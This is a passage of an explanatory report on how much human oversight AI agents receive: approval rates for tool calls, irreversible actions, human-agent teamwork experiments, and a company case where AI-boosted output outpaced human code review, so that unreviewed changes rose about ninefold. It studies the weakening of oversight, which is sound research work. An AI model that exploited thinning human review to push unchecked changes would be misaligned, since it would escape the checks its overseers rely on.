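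The 2.78% figure probably understates human control. Some templates save a reply as an email draft, which a person still has to send, but the method counts only explicit approval steps. Many templates are also demonstrations, and a company might add an approval step before using one. The templates alone don't show how often people run them or what happens when they do.

A third estimate comes from Anthropic's API data, where about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper bound, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Being involved in some way is also a much looser standard than approving an action beforehand, which helps explain the gap between 73% and 2.78%.

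People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, but longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Because Anthropic judged each call separately, the figure leaves out harm from a series of actions that each looked easy to undo. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is often easier than in other fields.

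### Whether a person and an agent do better together

Human help can improve an agent's work without making the pair better than the person working alone. Comparing the pair with the agent alone and comparing it with the person alone require separate experiments, and most studies make only one of these comparisons.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared human-agent teams with an agent working alone. In 150 sessions, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work used a GPT-4o agent to help them plan trips, analyse data or write the part of a research paper that discusses earlier work. Both the person and the agent could edit the work and send messages at any time.

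People preferred the team's result to the lone agent's for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the writing tasks. With 50 sessions per task, the 95% confidence interval for writing ran from 53% to 79%, so the advantage there could be small.

The participants were judging work they had helped to shape. They could also tell the agent their preferences, such as which sights they wanted to see, while the agent working alone never received this information. That is a benefit of working together, but it does not show that people were good at correcting the agent's mistakes. The experiment also did not include people working without an agent.

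Results were more mixed when a language model played the user. The table shows GPT-4o's results alone and with this simulated user, using a version of the agent that first decided whether to act, send a message or wait. The quality scores, out of 1, cover only finished work.

| Task | Finished alone | Quality alone | Finished with user | Quality with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 87.3% | 0.591 | 73.5% | 0.667 |
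| Writing about earlier research | 96.0% | 0.583 | 97.0% | 0.658 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% | 0.408 | 89.1% | 0.434 |

The quality of finished work rose on all three tasks, but the teams finished fewer travel plans and data analyses within the 30-step limit. If unfinished work scores zero, the average falls from 0.52 to 0.49 for travel and from 0.40 to 0.39 for data analysis, but rises from 0.56 to 0.64 for writing.

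A simpler version of the agent, without the extra decision step, did clearly worse on data analysis with the simulated user than alone. Its quality score was 0.311 with the user and 0.408 alone, and it finished fewer analyses. Agents often ignored the user's messages or repeated actions. The real participants made sure every task was finished, but Shao and colleagues still found communication failures in 65% of those sessions.

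How the person and the agent take turns also matters. In a smaller test, 20 professional travel planners and data analysts used one version in which they had to alternate with the agent and another in which either could act at any time. They preferred the second version 70% of the time, although its average score for travel plans was only slightly higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.81.

Comparisons like these leave out the effort people spend helping. A better travel plan may not be worth an extra hour of the traveller's time. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) uses the same three tasks to judge teams by effort as well as quality. It also warns that a shorter exchange is not always more productive, since a user may need several rounds to work out what she wants.

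The value of human help also depends on who gives it. In its June study, Anthropic had a model rate users' expertise in the task and look for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind of work and its estimated value, 15% of novices' sessions had verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and everyone else 5% to 7%.

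Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than a career in programming. In sessions that produced code, verified success was 34% for people in software-related jobs and 29% for others. But the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a smooth session could make its user look more expert, which would exaggerate the effect of expertise.

### Whether developers get more done

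Most studies of developers instead compare people working with and without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks. But in METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers working on open-source projects were 19% slower with AI. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly useful as a warning that AI can slow skilled people down.

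A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes it part of the project. The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

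AI may not have caused all of that rise. To separate its effect from other changes at the company, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. By April 2026, the estimated gain was 46%. The rest of the increase happened across the whole company at once, so the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it came from better models or other uses of AI.

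The heaviest users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing. Busy and productive developers may also use AI more, so this does not prove that heavier use would help everyone. The gain was 44% in newer code and a statistically uncertain 12% in code from before 2022. He and colleagues suggest this is consistent with the slowdown METR found, because the developers in METR's trial worked on mature projects.

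The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose, though the larger output was not necessarily more valuable. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

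Large gains on individual tasks may also carry over only partly into final output. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Demirer and colleagues attribute this to later human steps, which remain bottlenecks.

### How review becomes the bottleneck

Simple arithmetic shows why faster coding can have a limited effect. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two hours to review. If an agent makes the writing three times as fast, the total falls from eight hours to four, so the work goes twice as fast. Even if writing took no time at all, the two hours of review would limit the gain to a factor of four. In general, if writing takes up a share w of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

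1 / ((1 − w) + w/s)

The formula assumes that review takes as long as before, but it could take longer if the agent's changes are larger or harder to follow. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer.

The number of pull requests there grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews:

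| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew even more than their percentage, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. About 99 of those 310 had no human review, compared with 11 of the original 100, a roughly ninefold increase. People also reviewed more pull requests than before, about 211 compared with 89, but much of the increase consisted of approvals without a comment.

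The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes soon afterwards. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it does not rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands well enough to repair. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on its use, so other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers.

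Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The typical rate for those with traces of AI was about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused much of it. Among "fleet operators", where automation was heaviest, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

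*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests most needed their attention. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty handling the volume of pull requests. The developers with the most to review may be the most likely to seek help, so this result does not show that the tools fail.

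An AI reviewer can save time only if people trust it enough to skip some of the reviewing themselves, and then they may not catch the problems it misses. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. They also recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and track which code people no longer read.
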